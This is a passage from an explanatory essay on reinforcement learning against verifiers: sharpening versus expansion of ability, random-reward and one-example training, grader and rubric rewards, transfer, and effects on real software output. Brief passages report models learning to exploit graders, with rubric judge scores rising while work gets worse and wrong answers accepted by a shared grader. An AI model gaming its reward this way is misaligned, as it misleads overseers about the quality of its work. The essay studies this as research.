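| Qwen3-8B | Imitating a stronger model | 116 | 77 (66%) |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues count every newly solved problem as an expansion of ability, which is too generous. A model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts on average has an 81% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts in one run, and a 19% chance of solving it at least once in a second run of 1,024. A second run of the untrained model would probably solve a few of these problems too. DeepScaleR may also have been trained on some of them, since one of the two collections they come from was produced by the same project.

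The Nemotron models come from ProRL, a 2025 project that claimed prolonged training can expand what a model can solve. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL reported steady expansion on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problem, and plateaus on others. The results on MATH-Beyond make the claim look weak for competition mathematics, but they can't rule out gains on other tasks.

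Imitation did far better than reinforcement learning here, although the models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. The result shows that small models can learn to solve most of these problems by imitating solutions, so the difficulty for reinforcement learning may lie in finding the first successful solution. This result doesn't rule out reinforcement learning producing new reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found that imitation widened the range of problems a small model could solve, but the model it imitated, DeepSeek-R1, had itself learned through reinforcement learning.

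### Gains from almost no information

If training mostly brings out existing ability, even a poor reward might be enough to raise a model's scores. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. As Gupta and Joshi recount, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

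A random reward doesn't indicate which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues think the limit on the size of each update biases training towards the model's existing habits, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. Others suspect that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third group argues that the update limit has too little effect to matter and that gains depend on how strong the model is before training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are.

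*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the problems with random strings of tokens. When models were trained on these strings with random rewards, the results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction "Solve the math problem" came first. This happened in OLMo, Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour and random updates can then reinforce it.

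In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a reward for correct answers, but on only one problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as when it was trained on 1,209 problems.

One of the problems that worked well asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The recorded answer is 12.8, but the exact value is closer to 12.7, which the untrained model already gave in 57.8% of its attempts. The model can't have learned much mathematics from this problem. Some of the gain came from putting answers in the format the grader expected. Rewarding the model only for more varied output, without checking correctness, raised its score by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the gain from the single problem.

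A Qwen model's large gain on an old mathematics test is therefore poor evidence of new ability. Researchers need to run the same training with random rewards to see how much of the gain depends on the verifier.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) investigated why some models improve with so little guidance. When they trained models on eight mathematics problems, the reward for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept rising for about 300 steps, and its MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was close to its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained only 10.8 points.

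Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain why it learned poorly from weak guidance. The steps it wrote often didn't support its final answers, which suggests that it was memorising. Qwen also learned poorly from weak guidance on graph puzzles, which its earlier training had barely covered.

The team then trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on more mathematical text and taught it to imitate worked reasoning. The model could then learn from few examples, from noisy rewards and from rewards based on its own outputs, all of which it had failed to do before. The difference between Qwen and Llama therefore seems to come from their earlier training.

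### Evidence of expansion

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability comes from models whose earlier training is completely known. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pre-trained 100-million-parameter models only on generated problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths.

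Training raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems within the original range. But when the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the models had scored close to zero. The gains disappeared if the practice problems were too easy or too hard. Lucky answers can't explain the gains, because the grader also required every reasoning step to be correct.

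This could reconcile much of the conflicting evidence. Standard mathematics tests cover material that appears often in pre-training data, so training against verifiers has little left to add. But the experiment is small and artificial, and it doesn't establish where the limit is for a model trained on the web.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models gain new abilities by getting better at the parts of a problem and then combining them. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate to 90% per step, it will solve the long one 12% of the time.

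The model could already do every step before training, so this is sharpening. It is also expansion by the MATH-Beyond definition, because the model now solves a problem that it would almost certainly have missed in 1,000 attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tries to avoid the ambiguity by reserving "expansion" for problems the starting model can't solve with any number of attempts. But a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so hardly any problem would qualify, and the dispute between sharpening and expansion makes sense only for a stated number of attempts.

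Sharpening may be enough for people who can't check the model's answers. They couldn't pick out one correct answer from 1,000 attempts, so a model that is right 80% of the time is a great improvement for them. People who have a verifier can already let a model without this training try 1,000 times and keep the answer that passes, so they gain less from sharpening.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a drop in pass@256 is weak evidence of whether a model has learned anything new. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower its chance of solving other problems.

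Over 20 training passes through a set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became able to solve some problems it had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of the loss.

When the team updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's level on difficult benchmarks. GRPO normally makes no update when every answer to a problem is wrong, so this version penalises all eight answers, which makes other answers more likely.

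A method that puts most of the weight on these problems raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 changed by at most 0.4 points. The study is good evidence that ordinary training narrows a model's range more than necessary, but weaker evidence that a better method can widen it much.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looked for new abilities inside the model and found 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. These features may be new, or they may have been present earlier but too weak to detect.

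### A few different decisions

Some training gains depend on a small share of tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let an untrained Qwen3-4B model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained version's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

| Who writes the solution | pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
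| Untrained model | 10.0 |
| Untrained model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Untrained model, with about 4% of tokens from the trained one | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The mixture recovered about 90% of the gain. It also kept more of the untrained model's variety and solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

The untrained model could therefore produce most of the solution once something else had made the important choices. This supports the sharpening view, but the skill may still lie in those choices. A weak chess player who borrowed one move in 25 from a grandmaster might win many more games, but that wouldn't mean the grandmaster had little to add. The borrowed tokens also changed what came after them, and the average solution became nearly twice as long.

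### What this says about frontier systems

Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many used Qwen models. The leading companies don't publish their starting models or full training methods, so outsiders can't run the same comparisons on their models. Their training may well sharpen existing ability too, but these companies can also train for longer on a much wider range of tasks. If models gain most from problems just beyond their current ability, a developer could extend that ability repeatedly by supplying harder problems as the model improves, but an experiment with a fixed set of problems can't test this.

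AlphaProof is the best published example of a large system that seems to have expanded the range of problems it can solve, since earlier versions couldn't match its final network on past Olympiad problems even with far more search. In Yue's experiments, however, the earlier model caught up when given more attempts. AlphaProof had a huge supply of practice problems and a verifier that is very unlikely to accept an invalid proof, so its success may not extend to subjects with weaker verifiers.

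GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open Erdős problems show that a frontier model can find answers that haven't been published. They don't show which stage of training made this possible, because a better pre-trained model might also have found them occasionally without reinforcement learning. OpenAI could test this by giving the pre-reinforcement-learning version of the model thousands of attempts at the same problems. Lean would check the proofs, so correct numerical guesses wouldn't count.

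## Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to other work

Suppose a town council asks an AI model for a report on whether to build a flood barrier. No program can pass or fail the report the way Lean can a proof. Epoch AI points out that tasks that matter in the real world rarely have short right-or-wrong answers. One of its researchers tried to get AI to do his job, which included analysing a dataset and writing a publishable article about it.

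Training against verifiers could still improve such work, either because developers find ways to score it or because skills models learn on checkable tasks carry over to it.

### Why some work is hard to check

People call work "hard to verify" for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The flood report has most of the problems:

| Why checking is hard | In the flood report | What would help |
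|---|---|---|
| It is expensive | Tracing 300 figures to their sources | Money |
| It is slow | Seeing whether the barrier holds in a rare flood | Time |
| Tastes differ | Deciding whether the report is well written | More raters, who can show what most readers prefer |
| The goal is unclear | Deciding how much a few houses are worth protecting | A decision by the council |
| The judge lacks the knowledge | Deciding whether the model of the river is sound | A better expert, if there is one |

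Checking is often expensive. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and cites Brandolini's law, a maxim that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. But a developer with enough money can pay for the checks, so expense is the easiest of these problems to solve.

Slow checks at least give an answer eventually, as with forecasts. Paying for a scale model of the barrier, for example, can speed up the check a little, but the model only simulates the barrier.

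Researchers disagree about how to treat matters of taste. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) leaves them out because a poem has no objective standard to meet. *LLM verification* (2025) treats work as easy to check when human judgement is the ground truth, and hard to check when the ground truth is a fact about the world. Both positions are reasonable, since a developer can easily find out whether readers like a poem, but the answer depends on which readers they ask.

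More money doesn't help when people don't know what they want. *my ai model delta compared to christiano* gives the example of choosing the fridge that best serves the buyer's long-term values. Even if an AI supplied a proof that one fridge was best, the buyer doesn't understand their own values well enough to check whether the proof describes those values correctly. This is the fidelity problem from formal mathematics, except that here nobody can write down the original question.

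Lack of knowledge is harder to notice. Lopopolo, a software engineer, writes in *Aligned to whom?* (2026) that he is never satisfied with the code models write by default, and concludes that he shouldn't trust their accounting or legal work just because it looks fine to him. The council can hire a hydrologist to check the model's analysis, but if the analysis is better than any hydrologist's, it can't hire anyone more expert to check it.

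### Scoring free-form answers

Developers reward free-form answers in three main ways. They can have a language model compare each answer with a reference answer, have it grade the answer against a written list of criteria, or measure how likely the model being trained is to give the reference answer. All three need a reference answer or a list of criteria prepared in advance.

Checking an answer against a reference is difficult with simple rules. Suppose the reference answer to a medical question is "high blood pressure". A rule that requires an exact match rejects "hypertension", which means the same thing. A looser rule could divide the number of words the two answers share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The wrong answer "low blood pressure" would then score 2/4, or 0.5, while "hypertension" would score 0.

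Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used a language model as the grader instead. The grader sees the question, the reference answer and the last line of the model's response, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The reward is

p(1) / (p(0) + p(1)),

where p(1) and p(0) are the probabilities the grader gives to the two verdicts. If it gives 0.6 to "1" and 0.2 to "0", the reward is 0.75. An answer that the grader is unsure about therefore gets partial credit.

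The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on college exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. The questions were originally multiple-choice, but the team removed the options. Before training, the model answered 15.0% correctly. The table shows its accuracy after training on different numbers of questions:

| Training questions | Exact-match rule (%) | Trained grader (%) |
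|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 40,000 | 24.0 | 32.4 |
| 60,000 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 80,000 | 18.0 | 34.6 |
| 100,000 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

With the rule, more data made the model worse, and by 100,000 questions it had lost most of what it had gained. A 2025 version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge* reports that only 45.4% of the multi-subject questions had answers simple enough for a rule to check. The rule therefore probably rejected many correct answers to the rest, which may explain the decline. These errors recur whenever a correct answer is worded differently from the reference answer, so they don't cancel out as random errors do. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, though, because the larger runs presumably also trained for longer, which would have given any flaw in the rule more time to harm the model.

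Partial credit doesn't fix a bad scoring rule. The 2025 version also trained a model on school mathematics questions with long written answers. Before this training, the model got 43.4% right. This rose to 57.2% with a rule that checked whether the response contained the reference answer, but fell to 41.7% with a reward that gave partial credit for words shared with the reference answer.

The choice of grader also matters. When Su and colleagues used an off-the-shelf 7-billion-parameter model as the grader with one training method, the trained model scored 10.9%, worse than before training. It scored 30.3% with a grader ten times as large, and 31.2% with a 7-billion-parameter grader trained on the large one's verdicts. The team attributes the low score to small models often giving correct answers too low a probability. With another training method, GRPO, the model trained with the off-the-shelf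 small grader scored 27.1%.

The large grader, Qwen2.5-72B, also graded the final test. A model trained to satisfy it, or to satisfy the small grader that learned from it, may have learned to produce wrong answers that both accept, which the test would then count as correct. The large grader agreed closely with GPT-4o and with people on a sample of 500 answers, so it can't be wildly wrong. But a check on other answers can miss the grading errors that a model learns to exploit.

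This method keeps a link to ground truth, because someone who knew the subject wrote the reference answer, but the comparison is no longer mechanical. The method also works only if the reference answer can represent every good answer, and the flood report has no reference answer. Most of the exam answers were about four words long, and Su and colleagues leave proofs and other long answers to future work.

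For longer work, developers often use rubrics. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, by the venture capital firm Wing, describes the usual method, in which experts write a list of criteria concrete enough for a program to check one by one. A rubric for the flood report might require it to state the cost of the barrier, give a source for the frequency of floods and compare at least two alternatives.

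A report could meet all three criteria and still recommend the wrong barrier because its model of the river is faulty. The ground truth here is the expert's idea of what a good report contains, as interpreted by the person or model applying the rubric. A model can learn to exploit the difference between a high score and good work. In September 2026, Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that sells training data, reported that the judge's scores can keep rising while the work gets worse during training with rubrics. It proposed a fix based on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training.

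Whoever writes a rubric may also be wrong about what good work looks like. Lopopolo thinks models write needlessly defensive code because non-experts rewarded it during training, and he expects every rubric and automatic judge to have the same weakness. He infers this from the code, without evidence from the training, but this weakness is what one would expect if the people who write or apply rubrics know less than the best experts.

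### Using the model's own probabilities

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, do without a separate grader. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The training program removes the answer and puts the reference answer in its place.
3. It reads off the probability the model gives to each token of the reference answer, and averages them.
4. It subtracts the average probability the model gives to the same tokens without any reasoning. The reward is the difference, limited to the range 0 to 1.

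Suppose the reference answer has two tokens. Without reasoning, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.4. After reasoning, it gives them 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.85. The reward is the difference, 0.45. Without the subtraction, the model would get a high reward on any question where it already gave the answer a high probability before reasoning, even if its reasoning was poor.

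Averaging an answer's token probabilities gives a more stable reward than multiplying them. If the three tokens in an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large, although that token is still very unlikely. The average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

This method can give credit for reasoning that leads to "hypertension" when the reference answer is "high blood pressure", since a model about to write one will usually assign a high probability to the other too. But it never scores the answer the model actually wrote. Reasoning that makes several answers plausible, including the correct one, could earn a reward even if the model then gave a wrong one. The reward also depends on the model's own probabilities for answers given its reasoning, and these change as the model is trained.

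### Jagged ability or general reasoning

None of these methods covers everything people want from AI, so it matters whether the skills they train carry over to other work. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks because they are much easier to train on. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* goes further. It divides intelligence into an objective kind, for problems with verifiable solutions, and a subjective kind, for questions such as how to live a good life, and claims that only the first can be trained.

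Reinforcement learning can also be used on work that a verifier can't check, since reinforcement learning from human feedback trains models on subjective judgements. It is harder to tell whether people's ratings teach a model good judgement or only what raters like.

Others expect reasoning to carry over. Breaking a problem into parts, checking intermediate results and abandoning an approach that isn't working are useful in law and medicine as well as in mathematics. The mathematics-first training in *Reasoning Curriculum* relied on this expectation.

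The experiments in *RLPR* allow a test of whether skill carries over from mathematics to other subjects and vice versa. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematics questions. They also tested models that other projects had trained from the same base, including SimpleRL-Zoo, which was trained on mathematics. The general score is the average on four tests covering science and other subjects.

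| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | General tests (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.9 | 63.0 |
| Trained on mathematics, rule-based reward | 52.6 | 76.3 |
| Trained on other subjects, rule-based reward | 54.7 | 76.5 |
| Trained on other subjects, RLPR | 56.1 | 78.0 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 52.2 | 75.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the general score by 7.7 points, and training on other subjects with RLPR raised the mathematics score by 15 points. These gains are weaker evidence of transfer than they first appear, because training on other subjects improved MATH-500 slightly more than training on mathematics did, which would be strange if the gain came from learning mathematics.

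In the last row, Qwen's ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions helpfully and in the expected form, gave nearly the same scores as training on mathematics. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from the untrained model learning how to answer test questions. Results from TTRL, another method in the comparison, support this explanation. TTRL trained the same model on the MATH-500 questions without an answer key, treating the model's most common answer as correct, and still raised the general score to 50.5%.

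Results from other models better indicate how much of the gain remains without this effect. Yu and colleagues also applied RLPR to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Their MATH-500 scores rose by 4.0 and 3.8 points, each about a quarter of Qwen's gain. Either increase could be due to chance on a test of 500 questions, although their agreement is somewhat reassuring. Scores on the general tests rose by 8.0 and 9.5 points, but those tests are more similar to the training questions.

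Su and colleagues found a similar pattern with their exam questions, again starting from Qwen2.5-7B. These figures come from a single training method:

| Reward in training | Exam questions (%) | Five mathematics tests (%) | Three general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0 | 38.9 | 26.8 |
| Exact-match rule | 26.3 | 49.6 | 31.7 |
| Trained grader | 30.0 | 50.6 | 34.0 |

Models rewarded by the trained grader outscored those rewarded by the rule by 3.7 points on the exam questions, 1.0 on mathematics and 2.3 on the general tests, so the better reward helped less outside the training questions. Only about one in twenty exam questions was about mathematics, yet both rewards raised mathematics scores by more than 10 points, probably for the same reasons as in the other study.

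Neither experiment tests whether skill carries over to work like the flood report. All of the tests have answer keys, so they show only whether skill carries over from one checkable subject to another. *Infinite midwit* makes a similar complaint about psychology. People who score well on one intelligence test tend to score well on others, which many psychologists attribute to a single general ability, but the tests include only questions whose answers can be marked.

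*Benchmarking Real Work* raises the same objection to time horizons. It calls a task "fuzzy" if its goal is unclear or success is hard to check, and argues that long software projects contain many fuzzy tasks but existing evaluations include too few. If models are worse at fuzzy tasks, a time horizon measured on well-defined tasks will overstate the length of typical projects they can handle.

Research includes many tasks that are hard to check. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that a sense for good research ideas is hard to train because feedback takes so long. Even peer reviewers often can't tell how much an idea will matter. Some researchers therefore expect an AI research intern to take longer to build than recent progress in AI programming might suggest.

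### Finished work

If a model's gains are useful outside tests, they should eventually show up in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for them in software, which has some of the best automatic checks of any profession. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

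One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, and fixing problems. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180%, those 36 hours shrink to about 13 and the release takes 77 hours, so the team can produce 30% more releases. The two figures could therefore be consistent even if all of the additional code were good. But this example treats a rise in coding activity as a rise in speed, and some of the activity may be code that nobody needed.

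Human review is a likely bottleneck. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* argues that errors are worst when they are hard to spot and have serious consequences, such as hidden security holes in code or mistakes in structural calculations that would cause a building to collapse in a storm. Someone has to look for such errors even if they are rare. More capable models can make the problem worse because people give them harder tasks, whose results are harder to evaluate.

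Models might also do some of the reviewing. *LLM verification* suggests that they may be better at reviewing work than at writing it. This would help most where a document or program can be judged from its text alone, and less where its quality depends on outside facts, such as how customers will use a product.

Slow adoption is another possible explanation. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk at ICML, argues that factors beyond capability determine how AI is used, and that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Companies have to change how they work before they can benefit from a new tool, which takes time however good the tool is. On this view, small gains in output are weak evidence of what models can do.

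Downloads lagged behind the releases that AI helped produce, and slow adoption can't explain that gap. The additional software may have been less useful, but people also have limited time to try new programs, so total downloads might not rise much even if many excellent ones were released. Separating these explanations would require comparing the quality of individual programs.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of adoption by giving the work directly to AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two unpublished machine learning research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

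Slow adoption and a shortage of reviewers cannot explain that outcome, since the agents attempted the task and experts reviewed the results. It fits Wei's expectation better, because the agents succeeded at the part of the work that a computer can check and failed where success depended on judgement. The near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench Hard, by contrast, were for rerunning research that people had already done.

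This evidence is limited, however, because no successes in two attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 84%. The judges had worked on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach, though nobody is better placed to recognise a serious mistake. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents whole freelance projects, and people judge whether a client would accept the results. This measures performance on finished work more directly than a test with an answer key, but the results depend on the judges.

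Forecasts of AI progress can depend on how much AI's research judgement improves. *AI Takeoff* (2026), by the LessWrong user ronbodkin, models AI research that relies on two kinds of judgement. The first is predicting which small experiments will still work at a larger scale, which researchers can check by running them. The second is knowing whether the quantity being measured reflects what people want, which is much harder to check. If both improve at the same rate, the model predicts that AI will surpass top human experts in June 2027. If the second improves one-sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. This 20-month delay shows how much the forecast depends on skill carrying over from the first kind of judgement to the second. It isn't evidence of how much skill carries over, because the slower rate is ronbodkin's assumption.
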